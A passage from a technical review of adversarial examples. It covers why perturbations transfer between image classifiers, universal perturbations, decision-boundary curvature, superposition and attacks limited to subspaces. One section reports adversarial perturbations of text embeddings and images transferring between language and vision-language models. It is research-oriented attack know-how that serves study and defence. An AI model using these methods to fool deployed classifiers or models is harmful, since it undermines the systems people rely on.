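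This alignment is between two models' gradients at the same image. Earlier sections discussed the alignment between a perturbation and one model's gradient, but that alignment can't predict transfer by itself. The four GAAS directions built earlier for g show why. Let the source and target be two-class linear models with weights g and h, with the correct class leading by 3 in both.

| Direction | Cosine with source's gradient | Cosine with target's gradient | Step to target's boundary |
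|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.3, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| (0.3, −0.1, 0.9, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.31 |
| (0.3, 0.9, −0.1, −0.3) | 0.5 | −0.22 | never |

All four perturbations reach the source model's boundary at a length of 1.2. At that length, two have already crossed the target model's boundary, one would have to be almost twice as long to reach it, and one moves away from it. A step along the source's gradient reaches the target's boundary at a length of 0.88. This fits the MNIST results, where single gradient steps transferred more often than individual GAAS directions.

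Demontis and colleagues tested the prediction on 8s and 9s from MNIST and on DREBIN. Their sources and targets included linear models, support vector machines with curved boundaries and fully connected networks. They tested a more complex and a more heavily regularised version of each. On MNIST, they trained every source on 5,900 digits that were not used to train its target.

On both datasets, gradient alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the perturbations built on the source model and those built on the target. This is close to guaranteed, because in a nearly linear model the perturbation is just the rescaled gradient. Alignment also significantly predicted how many errors a transferred attack causes compared with a direct one, which is a better test.

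The target's error rate depends on the length of its gradient as well as on alignment. At a fixed attack size, a target with a short gradient may withstand even a perfectly aligned attack. Demontis and colleagues found that more regularised source models usually produced attacks that transferred better, even when those models were trained on only a fifth of the data. The loss of a complex source depends more on which examples it was trained on, so an attack can end at a peak in the loss that other models don't share.

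Attacks can transfer even to a model without a useful gradient, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient, yet attacks built on most of the other models fooled the forests on MNIST. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. On DREBIN, where an attack changed at most 30 features, the forests were much more robust.

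### Do models share fragile features?

The linear approximation gives the effect of aligned gradients but doesn't explain why independently trained models have them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen perturbation can destroy that correlation. Training for accuracy favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so models trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that changes those features should then fool all of the models.

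To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled them with the wrong answers. In one version, every class had a fixed wrong label. For example, every dog image might be perturbed slightly towards "cat" and labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on such images classified 43.7% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The features a person could see in the training images were paired with the wrong labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations how to classify unaltered images.

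Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when the wrong label was random, but that figure is harder to interpret. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, studied a random-label experiment with a total accuracy of 88% and calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, because the perturbations also contain faint traces of them. The fixed-label version is less open to this objection because the robust features in the original images favour the wrong label, so relying on them lowers test accuracy.

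Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on fixed-label images built with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The designs that did better on the original test set were also more vulnerable, when trained in the ordinary way, to adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50. The account predicts this result, but five designs are few, and some may have more in common with a ResNet-50 in other ways.

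### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attack need not use features that models share. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack and ten more, from different random starting weights, as a reference group. Each step of the attack pushed the first network towards a chosen wrong class and the other ten towards the correct class. He then tested the resulting perturbation on a newly trained ResNet18 outside the group.

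| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A network counted as fooled only if it output the class the attacker had chosen. Both attacks used the same limits on perturbation size, 8/255 under the max norm and 2.5 under the Euclidean norm.

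In the linear approximation, we can split each network's gradient into a part it shares with the other networks and a part of its own. PGD moves along both. Nakkiran's attack cancels the shared part, and the network's own part was enough to fool it almost every time. The new network wasn't among the ten he used for cancellation, so the shared part must be largely common to networks trained this way. All of them had the same design, so the experiment doesn't show how much networks with different designs share.

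Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-label training experiment. A new network trained on max-norm PGD examples classified 23.7% of the original test images correctly. One trained on his own examples classified 2.5% correctly, well below chance, because it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the shifted labels.

He called such adversarial examples bugs because they depend on quirks of one trained network. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that these examples exist and said they had never claimed that fragile features cause every adversarial example. They argued that the result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since a new network also learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. I think they are right about transfer. But both kinds of perturbation exist for the same images within the same limits, so we can't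 tell how many of the directions that fool one network involve shared features just by counting those directions.

Overfitting alone can make a model vulnerable. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 nearly all-black or all-white images with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet18 was robust after the first pass through the data, but once it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine failed similarly after fitting noise.

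### What recent studies find

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the idea that transfer depends on sensitivities the models share, but few compare gradients directly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for the source of these sensitivities in superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one also changes others.

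Their toy network receives separate evidence for each class, compresses it into fewer numbers than there are classes, and picks the class with the most evidence. The network is linear up to the class scores, so the best attack under the Euclidean norm follows the gradient of the difference between two scores. The angles between the stored features determine that gradient. The researchers varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated and compared networks trained from different random starts.

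| Correlation between inputs | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Across all classes | 98% |

Stronger correlations left the networks fewer ways to arrange their features, so they learned more similar arrangements and more attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that rotating all the stored features together does not change the best attack. In this toy network, a shared arrangement of features is therefore one way to produce aligned input gradients.

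The evidence from real images is less direct. Vision transformers (image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches) also arranged their classes similarly across training runs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between arrangements was 0.80 or higher. But the researchers didn't report how often attacks transferred between these networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and lists transfer among the things superposition could explain.

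Rotation matters a great deal if the attacker changes a network's internal features instead of the pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but represent their features differently. Any perturbation of the input affects both equally, but a perturbation of the first network's features may do almost nothing when applied to the second's. If the two sets of features differ by a random rotation, the transferred perturbation is as likely to help the correct answer as to harm it. In 512 dimensions, the average size of its effect is only about 3.5% of the original.

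The experiment used ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, while perturbations of later layers transferred much less often. However, the smallest limit on each change was 0.25. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that is about eight times the 8/255 limit in Nakkiran's max-norm test, so the result may not hold for small perturbations.

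Language models showed a similar contrast. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial changes to the text can transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues instead perturbed the vectors that represent text inside a model, and these perturbations mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model. The internal vectors of the fine-tuned versions were nearly parallel, with average cosines above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

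Adversarial text transferred between vision-language models, which take both images and text, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the target. But two earlier groups had found almost no transfer for adversarial images. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor image transfer to the adapter, the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. Each model's adapter does this differently, so they argue that an image acts more like a perturbation of the model's internal vectors than like an ordinary input. When they bypassed the adapters and optimised the perturbation against the language model alone, the perturbation transferred.

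This explanation needs some care because all these models take the same pixels as input. The paper's proof shows that if two models computed the same function of the image, a pixel perturbation would transfer perfectly between them, however different their adapters were. Since the perturbations fail to transfer, the models must respond differently to small changes in the image. Measuring the cosine between their gradients with respect to the pixels would test this directly, but Gupta and colleagues compared internal representations instead.

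Other recent studies cast doubt on whether the shared features have to be fragile. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations built on adversarially trained networks transferred more widely, even though adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. This is apparently because these networks rely on recognisable parts of objects that many other models also use. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2014, when examples from their adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one about twice as often as the ordinary network's examples fooled the trained one.

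In 2021, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* used robust features to build targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class. Such attacks tend to transfer less well between designs than attacks that accept any error. The account of Ilyas and colleagues is compatible with these results if it no longer requires the shared features to be fragile. An adversarially trained network still makes mistakes under attack, and those mistakes can involve features that other models share.

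*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) comes closest to a direct test on current classifiers. It compares which parts of the input each model is sensitive to. Similarity was positive between adversarially trained models, but near zero between ordinary models and between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. Perturbations transferred in the same pattern, even between models of different designs. Between adversarially trained models, plain PGD transferred about as well as the strongest specialised method in the comparison, which suggests that similarity between the models mattered more than the choice of attack.

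Two factors could explain why Nakkiran measured transfer rates of 52% and 82% for PGD despite the near-zero similarity between ordinary models. His networks all had the same design and training data, which would make their gradients more similar. A large perturbation can also transfer when the similarity is low. In the linear approximation, a perturbation ten times as long as the distance to the target's boundary transfers with a cosine of only 0.1.

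Which similarities between models matter for transfer can also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attacks on detectors of AI-generated faces. Transfer of the first attack depended more on whether the source and target had the same underlying network design, while transfer of the second, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, depended more on shared pretraining and training data. One possible reason is that the two attacks follow different parts of the gradients that the detectors share, but the study did not measure gradients.

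## Directions shared by many images, and directions that work with either sign

A perturbation can transfer between images as well as between models. The class-mean shift of Tramèr and colleagues is one example, because it moved every 3 in the same direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single vector that changes a network's prediction on most photographs, whatever their class (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016).

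Their algorithm starts with a zero vector v and works through a set of photographs. If adding v leaves a photograph's label unchanged, the algorithm finds the shortest extra step that takes the shifted photograph across the decision boundary, and adds that step to v. It finds the step with DeepFool, a method that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps just across it. If the new v is too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the size limit.

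The researchers ran this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of six networks, with a max-norm limit of 10 on a scale of 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, counting changes even where the original label was wrong. For GoogLeNet, 500 photographs, or one for every two classes, were enough to build a perturbation that changed the labels of more than 30% of new ones.

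Each network has many universal perturbations. Processing the photographs in a different order produced perturbations whose cosines with each other were at most 0.1. Fine-tuning VGG-F on ten universal perturbations reduced the success rate of a newly built one from 93.7% to 76.2%, and after a second round the rate was 80.0%. Retraining may have helped so little because there are so many different perturbations. Universal perturbations built for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of labels on the other five.

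### Singular values of the boundary normals

If the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools the network. For most ImageNet photographs, that noise has a Euclidean length of about 20,000, ten times the length of the universal perturbations built under a limit on Euclidean length.

To find out what CaffeNet's decision boundaries near different images have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary at the point where they meet. They scaled these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure, in decreasing order, how much of the columns' length lies along each of a set of orthogonal directions, the singular vectors.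 In a two-class linear model all the normals are parallel, so only the first singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix with random columns, which suggests that most of its normals lie near a subspace of few dimensions.

The researchers then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and tested it on images not used in the calculation.

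| Vector of Euclidean length 2,000 | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random | 10% |
| Random, within the span of 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

The input has about 150,000 entries, so 100 directions are a tiny part of the space. A rough calculation shows that flat boundaries could produce the 38% success rate. The paper takes successful random noise to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation, where d is the number of input entries, so the shortest perturbation has a length of about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of about 200 along a boundary normal that lies in the subspace, but half the time that component points away from the boundary. For a flat boundary between two classes, this predicts a success rate of about 40%. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores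 the part of each normal that lies outside the subspace. But if the boundaries are flat, no random vector from the subspace could be expected to succeed on more than half of the images, however long it was.

The test doesn't always work this well. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) repeated it with only the first five singular vectors of a set of adversarial perturbations. A random vector from their span changed 36% of labels on average in one case, but 1.7% in another, where the singular values fell more slowly.

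### Flat boundaries and boundaries that bend towards the image

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), by much of the same group, shows which boundary shapes guarantee a universal perturbation, with one theorem for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. Both theorems use the distance from an image to its boundary as the unit of length, so this distance is 1 for every image.

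For flat boundaries, suppose that a subspace with m dimensions contains at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the length of almost every normal. Then there is a vector v of length at most

√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

such that either v or −v changes the label of each image, for at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The proof draws v at random from the subspace and shows that the average success rate over draws is at least 1 − δ, so some draw must reach it.

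The theorem has to allow −v because a flat boundary lies on only one side of an image. In a two-class linear model with balanced classes, any single vector can fool at most half of the images, while its negative can fool the rest. In a linear model with L classes, the normals span L − 1 dimensions, so m is 9 for ten digits. The normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. With m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 82 times the distance to the boundary. The researchers concluded that flat boundaries can't fully explain why such small universal perturbations work.

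If the boundary is curved, a direction can work with either sign. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from the image, and that a step is taken at a right angle to the line between them. If the boundary is flat, no step in that direction reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 around a region that includes the image, the centre is 4 units from the image, on the side opposite the nearest boundary point. A step of length 3 either way then reaches the boundary, because 3² + 4² = 5².

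The second theorem extends this to many images. Let κ measure how sharply the boundary bends towards the image, so that κ is 1/(2R) for a circle of radius R, or 0.1 in the drawing. Suppose that in some m-dimensional subspace, for almost every image, the boundary bends by at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. Then a single vector of length at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, with no need for its negative.

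The second term is roughly the length of the right-angled step, 3.2 in the drawing instead of the exact 3. The first term allows for a randomly drawn vector that points partly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, so more shared directions help here, whereas in the flat theorem they weaken the guarantee. With κ = 0.1, m = 100, δ = 0.1 and β = 0, the bound is 5.6, compared with 165 for flat boundaries. (The paper prints one inequality in the curved model the wrong way round, which would count even an unperturbed image as fooled, but the proof uses the right one.)

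### Random vectors from the curved subspace

To check the curved model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. At the boundary point nearest each image, they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two tied scores, restricted to directions along the boundary. They averaged these Hessians and took the subspace spanned by the m directions with the largest positive curvature. When m was small, the boundary also bent towards most validation images along random directions in this subspace.

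They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the classifier on most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needs at least 2,000 images to build its perturbation. Random vectors from the span of the boundary normals changed fewer labels.

If flat boundaries separated only two classes, random vectors could not succeed 85% of the time. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and in the ten-class linear model described earlier, about nine directions in ten eventually lead to an error. The weaker result for the span of the normals is therefore better evidence for curvature than the 85% rate. In a linear model, only the part of a perturbation within that span affects the answer, so random vectors from another subspace should have no advantage.

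In slices through the decision boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary curved strongly towards the image along perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm ignores curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions. The curved subspaces of LeNet and Network-in-Network, both trained on CIFAR-10, also shared directions, which would help to explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

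### Class scores with two rising sides

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, applied the curvature analysis to one class at a time. To find directions for "frog", for example, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to push each one to the boundary with "frog". At each boundary point, they computed the Hessian of the frog score minus the original class's score. They then averaged the Hessians over the images and took the eigenvectors of the average as their directions. On average, the score difference bends upwards along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, downwards along those with negative eigenvalues, and hardly at all along those with eigenvalues near zero. A network of rectified linear units has no curvature in the strict sense, so they estimated the bending from gradients at nearby points.

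This leads to three predictions. A long enough step along a positive direction should make the classifier label other images as frogs, a long enough step along a negative direction should make it label frogs as something else, and a step along a flat direction should leave the label unchanged.

All three results held across four combinations of network and dataset, which included the networks Network-in-Network and AlexNet and the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the step along the most positive direction grew, the median score of the target class overtook the highest other score, whether the step was positive or negative. In one example, adding faint diamond stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

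Along such a direction, the score of a class was often roughly symmetric about some point s₀ and monotonic on each side of it. The score curves of different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The effect of a step along the direction therefore hardly depended on the rest of the image, which is why one perturbation can work on so many images. This also explains why universal perturbations move most images into a few "dominant" classes, which the 2016 study had reported but not explained.

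Jetley and colleagues suggest that contrast partly explains the symmetry. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful feature of natural images often has to ignore sign. They note that the symmetry need not hold for MNIST digits, which never appear with reversed contrast.

### One of the two signs does not follow the gradient

The inner products of d and −d with the loss gradient add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. If both perturbations change the class, at least one of them does so without a positive inner product. The rule that a perturbation needs a positive inner product to change the class therefore fails at least as often as both signs work.

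Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't count such cases, but their LeNet result implies a minimum. A random draw from a subspace is as likely to produce v as −v. If 85% is the average success rate over draws, each sign fails on 15% of images, so both succeed on at least 70%. At most one of v and −v has a positive inner product with the gradient, so at least 35% of all draws succeed without one.

The two signs succeed at exactly the same size here, but that size is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so by the √d rule successful random noise is about 55 times as long as the shortest perturbation. A perturbation a fifth as long as that noise is still about 11 times as long as the shortest one. The inner products with the gradient could also be close to zero, so the result doesn't show that a perturbation can point strongly against the gradient.

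Competition between classes could make both signs of a direction work without any curvature. In the ten-class linear model, the correct class's score rises relative to all the others along one direction in ten and falls relative to all the others along another one in ten. Along the remaining eight in ten, both signs eventually cause an error. But with linear scores, the two signs can't lead from a correctly classified image to the same wrong class, because a class that gains on the correct class in one direction loses to it in the other. Jetley and colleagues found that both signs led to the target class, so their networks' scores must have curved.

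The difference in length between the two steps depends on how far s₀ is from the image. Suppose the prediction changes to the target class at a distance of 3 from s₀ on either side. If s₀ is at the image, both steps have length 3, and the target's score has no slope along d at the start. If s₀ is 1 unit away, the steps have lengths 2 and 4. The longer step passes through s₀, where the target's score is lowest, so it initially makes the target less likely. As in the two-class model with a curved loss, the step against the gradient succeeds, but a shorter step in the opposite direction does too.

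Jetley and colleagues do not report how often both signs succeed on the same image, or how far the image is from s₀. They do observe that the score curves shift up and down between images but hardly change otherwise. If natural images differed much in their components along d, the curves would also shift sideways, so s₀ seems to be at about the same step for most images. However, the plots cover long steps, and a symmetry point that looks close on that scale could still be far from the image compared with the length of the shortest perturbation.

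### The same directions serve classification

Jetley and colleagues also tested whether networks need the vulnerable directions to classify images. They projected images onto the most curved directions for each class, discarded the rest of each image and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a fairly small number of directions was enough to determine the classifications, while the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the universal algorithm were concentrated in the subspaces that were most useful for classification.

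Accuracy along the most curved directions was almost the same on training and test images, and gaps appeared only when less sensitive directions were added. Jetley and colleagues therefore warn against blaming the vulnerability on overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin had suspected as the cause. A network can be vulnerable along a direction that also helps it classify new images correctly.

Curvature explains why both signs can work, but an attacker can find these directions without computing second derivatives. The singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern of accuracy, so Jetley and colleagues used them for the larger ImageNet networks. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) builds fairly effective universal perturbations from first derivatives alone, by looking for the input direction that changes a network's internal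 features most.

If a network classifies images using the same directions that adversarial perturbations use to fool it, a defence that removes those directions should also lower its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels across and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet. Its accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations built for the original network had fooled it every time. With the resizing added, they worked on only 41.65% of images, though making them ten times as long raised that to 88.30%. An attack designed to account for the resizing worked as well as before.

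This is good evidence against defences that only delete part of the image. It is less relevant to adversarial training, which can change how a network responds to a direction without removing it. Jetley and colleagues themselves attribute the fault to the network's response. When a subspace preserved enough of an image for a person to recognise the object, a very small perturbation within it fooled the network.

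### Features stored in overlapping directions

Superposition, the overlap of stored features that may help attacks transfer between models, could also explain why these directions exist. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the overlaps rarely add up, but an attacker can choose changes that all push the target's reading in the same direction.

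In the linear toy network of Stevinson and colleagues, the best Euclidean perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W compresses the input into the hidden layer and w_k and w_j are the vectors that read out the two classes. The formula doesn't contain the input, so a single direction serves every input for that pair of classes. All these directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the hidden layer. With 90 classes and 30 hidden dimensions, for example, the boundary normals span at most 30 dimensions. Superposition therefore fits the flat model with shared normals very naturally. A linear network can't reproduce the symmetric scores that Jetley and colleagues found, though.

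Perturbations found by PGD had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted directions. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the formula is simply the input gradient of the score difference, and PGD should follow that gradient in any nearly linear network. Varying the compression was a better test. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. (Success required that the true class, which the researchers could compute exactly, stayed the same.)

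The researchers trained vision transformers on real images from CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers compared such side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between the class vectors.

| Dimensions before the ten class scores | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy under attack |
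|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow. But widening the layer removed most of the overlap and left the network almost as easy to fool. Overlap between class vectors therefore can't be the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, although overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

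*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Its toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Making the features rarer led the network to store more of them per dimension and made it more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both the number of features per dimension and the vulnerability. But vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many are stored per dimension.

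Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in real networks, so the paper uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe internal activity as a few active features out of many. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than that of standard ones, as would be expected if the adversarially trained networks had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did, but FGSM images activated only 2% more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the claim that superposition is the primary cause as a broader interpretation from a workshop preprint.

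In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy network but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

The set-up almost guarantees this result. The attack's budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any weak feature, and the network gained little by storing one. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so its weak features don't predict a label, unlike the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that his version of the distinction is only an approximation, and names real networks as the next step.

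## Perturbations confined to a subspace

The subspaces in the previous section came from the network's own decision boundaries. An attacker who controls only some of the pixels, or one sensor out of several, has to work in a subspace that has nothing to do with the network. Godfrey and colleagues studied this case by drawing subspaces at random. They found that the success of PGD within a random subspace V of the input space X depends almost entirely on one quantity,

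ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where ε is the budget in the p-norm. An attacker with fewer dimensions can compensate with a larger budget, and the formula gives the exchange rate.

### Why the budget grows as the subspace shrinks

In a two-class linear model with weights w, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can reduce the correct class's lead by at most ε‖w‖. If the perturbation must lie in a subspace V, it can reduce the lead by at most ε times the length of w's projection onto V.

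To find that length, we can hold V fixed and draw the direction of w at random, which is equivalent to drawing V at random. We can also choose coordinates so that V is spanned by the first k of the n coordinate axes. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1 and average 1/n each, so the first k add up to k/n on average. The projection is therefore about √(k/n) times as long as w, and the budget has to grow by a factor of √(n/k).

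Projecting w onto a random 49-dimensional subspace, one sixteenth of MNIST's 784 dimensions, leaves about a quarter of its length. An attack that needs a perturbation of length 1.5 in the full space therefore needs one of about 6 in the subspace. With a single random direction, the required length grows by a factor of √n, as for random noise in the previous section.

Counting orthogonal directions gives the same factor. If we divide the 784 dimensions into 16 orthogonal subspaces of 49 dimensions each, each subspace holds about a sixteenth of w's squared length, so each contains an adversarial perturbation at four times the shortest successful length. GAAS also finds 16 directions at that length.

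Under the max norm, let V consist of k randomly chosen pixels. Each pixel can contribute ε|wᵢ|, so k of the n pixels contribute k/n of the total on average. With one sixteenth of the pixels, the budget has to be 16 times as large to reach the same total. The Euclidean length of the perturbation grows only fourfold, which matches the factor under the Euclidean norm. For example, changing 784 pixels by ε gives a length of 28ε, and changing 49 pixels by 16ε gives 112ε. However, a max-norm budget of 16/255 would have to grow to 256/255, which is more than a pixel can change.

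The four-pixel gradient (4, 2, 2, 1) is small enough to check every case. Suppose the attacker may change two of the four pixels, and average over the six possible pairs:

| Size measured by | Best rise, all four pixels | Average best rise, two pixels | Rise by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 9ε | 4.5ε | 4.5ε |
| Euclidean norm | 5ε | 3.39ε | 3.54ε |
| 1-norm | 4ε | 3ε | 4ε |

The max-norm row is exact, but the Euclidean row is slightly inaccurate because the formula uses the square root of an average instead of the average of the square roots. This error shrinks as the subspace's dimension grows. In a random 49-dimensional subspace, the length of the projection typically varies by only about 10%.

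The formula fails for the 1-norm. With p = 1 the exponent 1/q is zero, so the size of the subspace should make no difference. That would be true if the attacker could always change the steepest pixel, but half of the pairs leave it out. Godfrey and colleagues therefore exclude p = 1 from their law. In their MNIST tests with this norm, the results for large subspaces came close to a common curve, while small subspaces needed a larger budget. A correction based on the largest of k random weights helped for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the highest budgets. A larger budget can't make the best attack worse, so PGD was probably failing to find it.

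### What the overlapping curves test

The experiments used three networks:

| Data | Network | Accuracy without attack | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 98.95% | Whole validation set |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet9 | 91.72% | Whole validation set |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 72.84% | 10,000 |

For each image, the researchers drew a new set of random pixels and ran 16 steps of PGD. They tried 32 budgets and 32 subspace dimensions on the two smaller datasets, and eight of each on ImageNet. Some standard step sizes left part of the budget unused, so the researchers derived larger step sizes that let the attack use all of it.

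When they plotted the error rate against ε, each dimension gave a different curve. Rescaling ε by the formula made the curves nearly coincide, for both the max norm and the Euclidean norm, on all three datasets. They judged the match by eye and gave no numerical measure of fit. Part of the match is automatic, because every curve starts at the network's ordinary error rate and gets close to 100% under a strong enough attack, so the informative part is the rise in between.

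They also observed that success drops substantially only when the attacker can change less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold must depend on the budgets they tried, because by their formula, restricting the attacker to a tenth of the pixels has the same effect as dividing a max-norm budget by ten. How much that reduces success depends on the original budget.

Godfrey and colleagues take the match as support for the linear view, but the formula doesn't require linearity. It holds if the lead is any strictly decreasing function of w·δ, even a curved one, because the boundary is still flat. It also extends to many classes, because a large enough random subspace keeps about the same share of the weight difference for every rival class.

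If the boundary were curved, the required step would differ from the formula's prediction. In the circle from the previous section, the input is 4 from the centre and 1 from the boundary. If V keeps a quarter of the gradient's length, the formula predicts a step of 4, but a step of 2.16 is enough because the boundary bends towards the input. If the boundary bends away, the step has to be longer than 4, and in some cases no step reaches it. The overlap is therefore evidence that boundaries are nearly flat, on average, along the paths PGD takes in random subspaces. This agrees with the flat slices that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found along random directions.

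The kind of random subspace matters under the max norm. The proof assumes that V has coordinates that preserve the p-norm. Any set of pixels meets this condition, but a randomly tilted subspace meets it only for the Euclidean norm, because tilting spreads the projected gradient over all the pixels. For a linear model with ImageNet-sized inputs and normally distributed weights, a rough calculation gives a max-norm factor below 40, instead of 100, when the tilted subspace has one hundredth of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues tested tilted subspaces only on MNIST with the Euclidean norm, and got results similar to those for random pixels.

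### Viable subspaces and the margin

A black-box attack called SimBA changes as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 coordinates of an ImageNet image, yet succeeds more than 98% of the time. To explain such results, *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* defines which subspaces are good enough for an attack on a two-class model.

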